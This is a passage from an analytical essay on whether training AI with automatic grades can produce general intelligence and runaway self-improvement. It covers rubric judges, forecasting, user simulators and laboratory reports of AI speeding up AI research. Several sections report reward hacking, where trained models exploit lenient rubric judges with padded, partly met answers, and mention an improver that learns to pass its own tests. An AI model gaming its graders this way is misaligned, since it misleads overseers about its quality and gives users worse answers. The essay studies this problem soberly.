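Answer A names the formula without working it through, and scores 3.6 out of 5.3, or 0.68. Answer B, which recommends about five times the safe dose, scores 0.38 from a strict judge and 0.51 from a lenient judge that credits the half-met criterion. If the 16 answers average 0.45, training with the strict judge makes answers like B less likely, but training with the lenient judge makes them more likely.

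Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric but gave a single mark out of ten. They tested the model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. It scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's marks without a rubric. On a multiple-choice science test the advantage was up to 7 per cent. A smaller experiment varied what the judge had to work with:

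| What guided the judge during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A checklist therefore helps even when no expert has answered the question, although the best AI-written one was based on a good answer. Using checklists greatly reduces the amount of marking people have to do, but it still requires human expertise.

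The medical scores need some caution because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as judge in both training and testing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medicine, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the criteria it newly credited early in training, and 65 per cent by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both judges made much the same mistakes, giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic.

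A better judge can't make up for a bad rubric. Even after a model was trained with the stronger judge, models marking with the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of medical questions. When the same models marked without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual accuracy and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer could mislead someone.

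*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline and traced part of it to adding up scores. Training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, which mostly concern whether an answer gets the main decision right. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. One of these was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

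The researchers could detect the problem before any training by editing the original model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. They then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned credit for a stage of the consultation only if it met every criterion in that stage and avoided a stated serious failure. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the original model's 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent hardly helped.

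The damage varied by field. In creative writing, two AI judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in about 1 per cent of comparisons and the other in 90 per cent. Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence of writing quality, because the judges may share a taste that readers don't. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable grader tend towards fluent but poor text, or "AI slop".

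Researchers are trying several other fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some of the criteria at random during training, so the model gains less by exploiting any one of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric before training starts. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a conference talk, reports that rubrics revised during training by comparing the model's own answers worked better than fixed ones written by people. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining exact grades for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

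### Checkable parts and recorded outcomes

Another approach is to find the parts of a task that have answers. For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues collected questions with short answers from web pages in many fields. They trained a small model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, so that "half a mile" could match "2,640 feet". *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on an interview discussed below, argues that more work is verifiable than it seems if you also count its necessary parts.

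For the court summary, a program can confirm that every quotation appears in the records and that the dates match. A lawyer can look for omissions by reading 100 randomly chosen pages of the 3,000. If the summary missed something important on 90 pages, the lawyer has about a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one of them. If it missed something on only three pages, the chance is about 10 per cent, though one of those three could decide the case. A summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is accurate, so a grader that checks only individual parts will miss some of the worst failures.

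When a task's answer would take too long to arrive, trainers can use past questions whose answers are already known. They show the model only what people knew before a certain date, ask for the probability of a later event, and score the forecast against what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

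This score, where lower is better, rewards honest uncertainty. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.21 on average, while one who says it is certain scores 0.30. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27 per cent this way and halved its calibration error, the mismatch between its stated probabilities and how often the events occurred.

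Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model gather its own evidence too. They trained it on more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and filtered out search results published after each question's cutoff. The model learned to search less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8. It finished ahead of four leading models at about 5 per cent of the running cost. It only narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 on 265 questions (lower is better), so the cost saving is the more convincing result.

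*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) warns that when a model learns forecasting from past events, online searches can leak the outcome, and that betting sites cover an unrepresentative set of questions. It uses questions generated from daily news instead. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet and updating the model once they have. Its models improved over successive days of training, but the method only works for events that resolve soon.

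The larger limitation is that history records the result of only one course of action. If a publisher launched a magazine at £5 and sold 40,000 copies, no record shows how many it would have sold at £4. Forecasting practice can teach a model what is likely to happen, which helps with planning, but it gives much less direct evidence about which plan would have been best.

### Simulated and real people

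A simulator can try both prices, but its customers must behave like real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this by having 451 people and 31 AI models play the customers in 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The AI agent serving them succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

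The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They volunteered information, stayed polite and rarely complained. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49 per cent were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's. The human participants also disagreed with the automatic grader, which checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state. They judged 71 per cent of the attempts it marked as failures to be successful, and 33 per cent of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of those disagreements may come from known faults in the benchmark, and the participants were acting out a script.

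In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. Training with a model told to play a user produced no measurable improvement, and people preferred that assistant to the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time. Training with a simulator fitted to real chat logs raised this to 58.1 per cent.

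In an automated test based on real conversations, the assistant improved further with a larger fitted simulator, but not with a larger role-playing one. The fitted simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing, role play and editing, with no clear difference in mathematics or programming. So simulation can help with the tasks that are hardest to grade, provided the simulator is fitted to real people's behaviour.

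The most direct source of that behaviour is deployment, where a company releases a model and learns from what customers do. This works best for short, frequent tasks. A company needs roughly 10,000 conversations with each version of a model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the new one satisfies 52 per cent of users instead of 50. A popular chatbot can collect that many quickly, but an adviser who handles ten company mergers a year never will. Customers' reactions are also another imperfect score, because customers may reward flattery or approve of an answer whose mistakes only appear later.

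### Reed's case for practice in the real world

In his May 7 essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that deployment is unavoidable. He claims that automated research inside a data centre would not quickly produce superintelligence, because the system would improve at tests while falling behind on the skills those tests are meant to measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, and he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible.

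He begins by claiming that nobody gets good at most things without practice. His evidence is the jagged capability of current models and the week an engineer at Mechanize spends on each training task. The weak transfer between training environments supports this claim, though the experiments on combining skills suggest that a model doesn't have to practise every combination.

Reed then argues that the data for practice is usually missing. Programming is unusual because the code people left online is the work itself, while for most other jobs the internet holds descriptions and advice. He says there is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning no public archive of start-ups negotiating their second major round of funding. He compares training on advice about negotiation to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

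This argument is persuasive for public data but less so for private data. Companies hold recordings of sales calls, drafts with a manager's corrections, and records of which bids won. Reed recognises this and expects the owners of such data to have more bargaining power than they realise. An AI laboratory could buy some of this data without first deploying a model in each business, although old records have the same limitation as old magazine prices.

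He then rejects simulation for two reasons. First, automated researchers can't tell whether a skill has improved without seeing it used. He points to the software maintainers who rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed their tests. The second, deeper reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers' preferences are scattered among millions of people and only become visible when they choose, so data about how the market will respond to a product doesn't exist before it goes on sale, and no simulator could recover it, however intelligent.

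The experiments with simulated users fit the first reason well, but they also show a way round part of the problem. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from conversations people had with much older models, and it still improved an assistant for new users. It needed data on real behaviour, but people didn't have to supply more for each new model. Hayek's point is strongest for products unlike anything on sale. Human managers lack the same data, though, so an AI would only have to guess better than they do to be very valuable.

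Reed concludes that the missing data will come from deploying AI throughout the economy, or from laboratories rebuilding parts of the economy, for example by running their own factories. Both take time and money. A reader commenting on Reed's essay doubts that this is much of a barrier, since companies will deploy AI in the easiest industries anyway and the models will become more general in the process.

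### Learning faster, or learning on the job

One reply to Reed is that future models will need far fewer examples. If a skill now takes 100,000 examples and only 200 exist, a 500-fold improvement would be enough. Reed answers that no improvement helps if there are no examples. That is true, but few jobs have none. Even someone negotiating for the first time has bargained over chores and read other people's accounts. The reply is therefore stronger than Reed allows, provided that models improve that much. He doubts they will, because he thinks better data explains more of past progress than better algorithms do.

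Another reply is that a model could be deployed without training for its job and learn as it works. Reed doubts that automated researchers could design a good method for this without a varied set of real problems to test it on. They could start by developing the method on some games and programming tasks and measuring how quickly a model using it learns others. The recent improvement over repeated playthroughs of a board game suggests that such progress is possible, but the researchers would still need to test the method in a real office to find out whether it works there.

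Learning on the job would also take calendar time. Suppose a model needs ten rounds of experience, each building on the last. Ten rounds of ten-minute customer-service calls would take less than two hours, but ten rounds of three-month negotiations would take two and a half years. Running thousands of negotiations at once would make each round more informative but no shorter. Reed's argument is strongest here, as a claim about how long AI would take to learn some skills rather than whether it could learn them.

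### Transfer from tasks that have a grade

The most important reply for the wider argument is that practice on gradeable tasks also improves performance on tasks without a quick or objective grade. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward* with copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each trained on 5,000 prompts. One copy practised mathematics with an exact grader. Another practised open-ended conversation, scored by a reward model trained on human preferences. The table also includes Ma and colleagues' model, which trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields. The two conversation scores measure how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to another model's.

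| Training | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) | Mathematics (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 26.5% | 71.6% |
| Mathematics, exact grader | 29.9% | 64.2% | 79.8% |
| Checkable questions in many fields | 30.3% | 65.0% | 77.0% |
| Open-ended conversation, reward model | 61.2% | 79.4% | 79.2% |

On two conversation tests, training on mathematics alone produced 45 per cent and 71 per cent of the gain that came from practising conversation directly. That is a lot of transfer between such different subjects. Some of it may come from learning to answer in an orderly way, because the original model had no training as an assistant. In the other direction, practising conversation produced 93 per cent of the gain in mathematics that came from practising mathematics directly.

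However, the extra checkable questions barely improved conversation. This suggests that transfer from checkable tasks levels off, at least for a small model, and that further progress needs a grader that rewards the qualities people want. Conversation is also an easy case, because people can compare two replies in seconds and a reward model can learn from those comparisons, whereas nobody could collect similar judgements about a thousand corporate strategies.

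In an online discussion of how far RLVR generalises, one participant guessed that training on gradeable tasks would most likely take 3 to 10 times as many samples to match direct practice on a related task that is hard to grade. The example was training on olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer. Another participant guessed that less than 10 per cent of the improvement carries over to unverified tasks. Yin and colleagues' results don't fit a fixed multiplier between 3 and 10 well, because 46 times as many questions should then have been plenty. However, mathematics and conversation are further apart than the tasks in the example.

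A third participant suggested that training on programming teaches a model to read the instructions before starting, keep notes it can follow later, and check its work. These habits might carry over because they are useful almost everywhere, unlike knowing where to put a function in a program. This would explain an early gain that then levels off, since a model only has to learn the habits once.

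Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects transfer to go much further. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026, he gave a 90 per cent chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He was most confident about verifiable tasks, and expected AI to handle programming from start to finish within one or two years. He said his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

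Amodei was still almost certain that AI would learn to do these tasks, because Anthropic was already seeing substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to others. He compared this with the early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of texts and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it for. He expects the same to happen as reinforcement learning covers more kinds of task. If he is wrong, he said, AI will do all the verifiable tasks and many, but not all, of the others.

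Reed finds the comparison with GPT-2 weak, and Amodei gave no measurements to support it. The comparison is at least a reasonable hypothesis, since breadth also helped in the experiments with hundreds of environments. But the web text that GPT-2 learned from already included novels and strategy documents, whereas a broader set of graded tasks would still leave out the tasks nobody can grade. Success on those would depend on transfer alone.

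### Whether taste matters

The engineer in the 2023 discussion would have considered much of this irrelevant, because people can measure success in industry, construction and software, and skills in those fields would be enough for a machine to copy itself. On this view, ungradeable tasks would limit what AI is like but wouldn't stop it from sustaining itself.

This is a fair reply to the objection about novels, but it deals with only one of the obstacles. Whether a factory works is not a matter of taste, but finding out may take years and cost billions of dollars. Simulation is more useful for factories than for customers, because steel doesn't respond to prices as people do. Even so, Reed doubts that an AI could design a superior military drone without seeing its first prototypes crash. A machine that depended on people for land, permits or parts would also have to negotiate with them.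 The engineer's system would therefore still need slow and expensive practice in the physical world, even if it could do without a sense of style.

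## Checking whether each improvement speeds up the next

AI research is easier to practise than running a factory, because most of it happens inside computers. This supports the fourth premise, that improving AI is a task that can be graded automatically. But runaway improvement also requires each gain to make the next one larger or quicker, and a laboratory could use AI to improve AI for years without that happening.

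### When gains grow and when they fade

Suppose the first round of improvement raises a system's score by 10 points, and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is 0.7, the gains are 10, 7, 4.9 and so on. For any r below 1, the total gain never exceeds 10 / (1 − r), which is about 33 points when r is 0.7. If r is exactly 1, the system gains 10 points every round. If r stays above 1, the total grows without limit.

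| r | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22 | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 | 33 | 159 | 573 | None |

After three rounds, the systems with r at 0.9 and 1.1 are only 6 points apart, although the first will never pass 100 and the second will keep improving without limit. A laboratory can therefore learn very little from a few rounds of good results about which kind of system it has.

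The value of r depends on how good the system is at finding improvements and on how hard the remaining ones are to find. Suppose each round makes the system 20 per cent better at finding improvements but uses up the easiest ones, so the same effort finds 30 per cent less. Then r is 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84, and the gains add up to about 63 points, compared with 33 if the system had not got better at finding improvements. This is recursive self-improvement in the sense used here, because each gain helps to produce the next. The gains still shrink towards zero, though, so a laboratory could honestly report recursive self-improvement without being anywhere near an intelligence explosion.

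The model also measures progress per round, not per month. If each gain is 10 per cent smaller than the last but takes 20 per cent less time, monthly progress speeds up. If the first round takes a year, the system approaches its limit of 100 points within five years, accelerating throughout. So progress can accelerate for some time even when r is below 1.

### Work that doesn't speed up

Gains can shrink because AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. In a ten-week project, for example, programming and running analyses might take eight weeks and deciding what to do might take two. If AI makes the programming and analyses ten times as fast, they take 0.8 weeks and the whole project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if they took no time, the project would still take two weeks, so speeding them up can never make it more than five times as fast.

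Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The law has an awkward consequence for recursion. Suppose every new generation of AI doubles the speed of the same eight weeks of work:

| Speed of the AI's share | Length of the project | Time saved by the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 weeks | |
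| 2 times | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 4 times | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 8 times | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| 16 times | 2.5 weeks | Half a week |

The AI improves as much in each generation as in the last, but each doubling saves half as much time as the previous one, so r is 0.5 when measured in weeks saved.

This changes if AI takes over some of the slow part. Once the project is down to 2.8 weeks, doubling the AI's speed again would shorten it to 2.4 weeks, while halving the time spent on decisions would shorten it to 1.8. So over a long series of improvements, it matters a great deal whether AI can learn the parts of research it currently does worst.

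### Which parts of AI research have a grade

"AI research" covers some of the most gradeable work there is and some of the least.

| Task | What would grade it | Usual wait for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code run faster | Running time, as long as the results stay correct | Seconds to hours |
| Lowering a small model's loss (its error in predicting text) | The loss | Minutes to days |
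| Improving a model's skills after its initial training | Benchmark scores | Hours to weeks |
| Finding out whether a method works in the largest models | A full training run | Months |
| Making a model that people find more useful | Customers' behaviour | Until after release |
| Choosing what to study | The value of the results, compared with those of the projects nobody chose | Years, or for ever |

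The first two rows meet nearly all of the conditions for RLVR, but even there the computing power needed for each attempt rises quickly. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked without help on the optimiser of a small language model, the part of the training program that decides how to adjust the weights. Each of the 153 runs used eight Nvidia H200 chips for up to eight days, so the longest took about 1,500 chip-hours. Comparing 16 attempts of that length in RLVR would take almost 25,000 chip-hours. Laboratories' own tests are often much smaller. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's has the AI optimise a model on ordinary processors, and OpenAI's uses one chip for less than a day.

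The forum essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that evidence about a research idea is sparse and arrives long after the idea. It predicts that laboratories will train models on the whole sequence anyway, from idea to code to experiment to result. It also argues that laboratories can gain a lot before this works, just by making human researchers faster.

Running many cheap experiments can make up for poor judgement about which ideas to test. Suppose one idea in 50 works and a researcher can test ten a year, so she has a success every five years on average. If her ideas become twice as likely to work, she has one every two and a half years. If AI instead lets her test ten times as many ideas with the original success rate, she has two successes a year. This doesn't work when testing an idea takes a full training run, since no laboratory can afford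 a hundred of those a year.

### AI at work on its own training

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which has figures up to May 2026, is the most detailed public account of AI helping to build its successors. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the training computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

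Such a repair speeds up the training of the next model, but only once. The same is true of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service to a thousandth of the previous rate. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that people wouldn't otherwise have done, so the estimate doesn't mean the company is four years ahead.

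Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times figure as a real speed-up in training, since it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Many engineers have already worked on the code for a laboratory's main models, so it presumably leaves much less. The test does show that the models have become far better than people at this kind of optimisation.

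A more ambitious project gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed all the experiments themselves and closed 97 per cent over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

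That is real research, but it sits near the top of the table because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. An improvement that stops working on the next model doesn't help the next round, however well it scored.

### What the laboratories report

People in the industry use the word "recursive" loosely. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", but notes that people still select the research goals. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that observers disagree about whether researchers' use of AI is the start of Good's feedback loop or just gives them new tools. The companies' figures don't settle this, partly because they measure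 different things.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its main codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

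By Amdahl's law, these numbers could be consistent with a modest change in the pace of research. If writing code takes half of a project and becomes 8 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. At Anthropic, the delay has already moved to code review, because people struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Anthropic has given Claude some of the reviewing too. A test on past changes found that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's website.

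Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up, and it tried to measure how quickly this lead is shrinking. Researchers collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the suggestions with what the person did. It rated the best model's suggestion above the person's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

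People had chosen badly at all of these moments, so the 64 per cent figure overstates how often the model would do better overall. At 127 other moments, where the person's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would do better than the researcher roughly 42 per cent of the time. The judge also had the result of the person's choice but had to estimate the result of the model's. The rise between models is more informative than either figure, though it covers only five months.

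Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good judgement, the company's evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because most progress comes from scaling things up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The premise may well be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If choosing research directions takes 5 per cent of the time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research goes 20 times as fast and then stays at that speed. That would be an extraordinary change, but research would keep accelerating only if AI also reduced the time spent choosing directions.

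Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components while people remained involved. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, the model's documentation lists the company's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

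Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that AI made 91.3 per cent of Google DeepMind's code changes as of September. However, only 11.9 per cent of the requests to merge changes were fully autonomous, meaning that the AI needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, corrected the work several times or rewrote important parts. The 11.9 per cent figure is more relevant to recursion because it reflects how much human steering the work needed, not just who typed the code. But it puts a change that needed three short instructions in the same class as one that an engineer largely rewrote.

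In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper uses the term to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors, a much broader meaning than a system that improves itself unaided.

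With that meaning, the interview and the October report can both be right. Suppose each generation of AI makes the laboratory 25 per cent better at finding improvements, while the remaining improvements become 20 per cent harder to find. Then r is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so progress doesn't accelerate. AI is still a major factor in progress, because without it each gain would be a fifth smaller than the last. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

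Computing power may also limit the pace. Anthropic expects that if AI systems built their own successors, progress would depend entirely on the available compute or on how quickly those systems found more efficient algorithms. Recursive improvement is easier through algorithms, because an AI can invent an algorithm much more easily than it can build a data centre. But researchers need chips to test which algorithms work, so writing code faster may only mean waiting longer for chips. AI can relieve some of this shortage by making experiments more efficient, which is one way gradeable work could speed up the rest of the research.

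All of these sources have an interest in the answer. A company selling AI or raising money benefits if people believe its models are already building better ones. In a safety assessment, the same company benefits from finding that its models have not crossed a threshold. This doesn't make the figures false, but it is a good reason to give more weight to statements that go against the source's interest, such as Anthropic's warning about its own code counts.

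### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts most of what the laboratories say about their use of AI but rejects the idea of an explosion. He gives three conditions for runaway recursion: models must keep producing better models in a closed loop, each model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. In the growth model, this means r must rise above 1 and stay there. Lambert expects friction to prevent this and thinks that, in retrospect, progress will look more linear than exponential, which corresponds to an r of about 1.

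Some of the friction arises because only a narrow range of research can be automated. Agents can already lower a model's loss by running experiments on their own, but a lower loss doesn't always produce a model that people find more useful. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which engineers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and no single number measures how well they do this.

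This fits the evidence on reward hacking and on Epoch AI's real tasks. Lambert's historical comparison is less convincing. AutoML, software that searched for better model designs, caused great excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job. Those programs mostly searched among options that people had laid out, as in the engineer's 2023 proposal, while current agents can write new code and read the results.

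Lambert also expects little from adding more agents. A researcher can use three or four well, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Suppose a model knows 50 approaches to a problem and each agent picks one at random. Two hundred agents will try about 49 of them, so another 9,800 agents can add only about one more.

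Lambert thought it nearly impossible to direct 10,000 agents at one problem, but OpenAI's proof about fluid flow later came from a search of about that size. Agents can also assign tasks to other agents, so one person doesn't have to think of every task. The objection is therefore weaker than it was, but it still applies to much of AI research, because most questions about how to train a model have no equivalent of a proof checker.

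The remaining friction is political, because experiments on the largest models cost so much that people will continue to decide who gets the chips. Lambert himself considers this a fairly small obstacle, and it may already be weakening. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents control part of the computing power used to develop the next versions of Gemini. But a laboratory might let agents manage small experiments and still leave decisions about billion-dollar training runs to its executives.

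Lambert's argument draws on what Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the complexity brake, the idea that further progress becomes harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak support, since patent counts don't measure the value of the inventions. One reader replied to Lambert that better models will be able to generate almost unlimited useful training data in mathematics, and then in programming and physics. This is plausible for fields with exact graders, but it doesn't address the parts of AI research that lack them.

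Lambert's argument is only about speed. He thinks AI may soon be able to replace most remote workers, an ability many people would call general intelligence. If he is right, the third premise could be true even if the fourth is false.

### A better agent and a better improver

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey published in November, state precisely what recursion adds to ordinary improvement. They write one round as:

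X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k))

Here k is the system's version number. X is whatever the round changes, such as the model's weights, the program around the model or the tasks it practises on. Φ is the feedback, which includes test scores and human comments. I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes.

In ordinary improvement, the thing being improved changes but the improver stays the same. AlphaGo Zero's learning procedure, for example, stayed fixed as its play improved. In recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the improver. Liu and colleagues emphasise that a system can keep producing better agents with a fixed improver, so a series of better agents doesn't show that the ability to improve them has grown.

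The latest model is only one part of a laboratory's improver, which also includes the researchers, the chips, the benchmarks and the meetings at which people decide what to try. If a new Claude is much better at medicine, the agent has improved but the improver has hardly changed. If it is better at finding faulty settings in a training cluster, the improver has changed a little. Better judgement about which experiments to run would probably change the improver a great deal. A general index averages over all these skills, so a rising score doesn't show how much the improver has changed.

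The survey also warns that the improver can get worse. Errors can accumulate from one version to the next if the feedback is biased or a change to one component interferes with another. An improver that learned to pass its own tests more easily would appear to be speeding up while its real gains shrank.

### What would show r above 1

To measure r, researchers first need a scale on which equal gains mean the same thing. They can use the amount of computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard on tasks that played no part in its development, counting each halving of that amount as one step. This works better than percentage scores because it has no maximum score. A percentage can't exceed 100, so the gains on any one benchmark must eventually shrink.

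Now suppose a laboratory keeps its staff and its research computing constant and records how long each halving takes:

| | First halving | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains that speed up | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| Gains that slow down | 12 months | 13 months | 15 months | 17 months |

In the first row, the second halving comes 12/10, or 1.2, times as fast as the first, and each later one is faster than the one before. If this pattern held for more than two or three steps, and outside tests confirmed that the models were as good as they seemed, it would be strong evidence that r, measured as progress per month, was above 1. More steps are needed because measurements are imprecise. If researchers can measure each step only to within 20 per cent, the ratio of two steps is uncertain by nearly 30 per cent, so they could mistake an r of 0.9 for one of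 1.1.

Keeping the inputs constant is the hardest part, because laboratories buy more chips every year. If a company doubles its research computing while the time to the next halving falls from 12 months to 10, the extra chips may account for the whole change. Growth in computing may also explain why the doubling time of METR's time horizons has shortened.

A swap test that gives the old and new improvers equal budgets would control for the chips, but few of the audited papers that claimed a better improver included one. A swap test alone also can't show whether the pace is rising. In the earlier example, the improver gets 20 per cent better each round while improvements become 30 per cent harder to find. A swap test would correctly give a ratio of 1.2, but the actual gains would still shrink, with r at 0.84. Researchers therefore need the series of halvings to check whether the pace is rising,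 and the swap test to check whether AI is responsible for a change in pace.

Outside the laboratories, the best available evidence is the record of published algorithms. In January 2026, researchers using a simple model and very little computing reported new best results on all five optimisation problems they tried. METR (2026) had therefore expected AI to speed up the field as a whole, but in August it found no appreciable acceleration yet in the public record, which it called somewhat puzzling. Such successes may still be too few to affect the total, or they may be concentrated on problems that few people had worked on. The laboratories also say they have used AI to find efficiencies in their own systems, but they rarely publish these, so a company's gains could begin to accelerate well before anyone outside could measure it.

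## Turning the answers into a forecast

None of the four premises is certain. The simplest way to combine them into a forecast is to give each a probability and multiply, but this is easy to get wrong.

### A worked estimate

A probability needs a deadline, so suppose the forecast is for the end of 2030. The four premises then become three conditions:

1. Automatic grades, with little help from people, are enough for models to master most gradeable tasks (the first and second premises).
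2. If so, the skills add up to general intelligence (the third premise).
3. If both hold, each improvement in AI speeds up the next (the fourth premise, in the strong form that runaway improvement requires).

The chance that all three hold is:

P(1, 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 if 1 holds) × P(3 if 1 and 2 hold)

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, chosen only for illustration, multiply to 0.225. So someone could think each condition is at least as likely as not and still expect the whole argument to fail.

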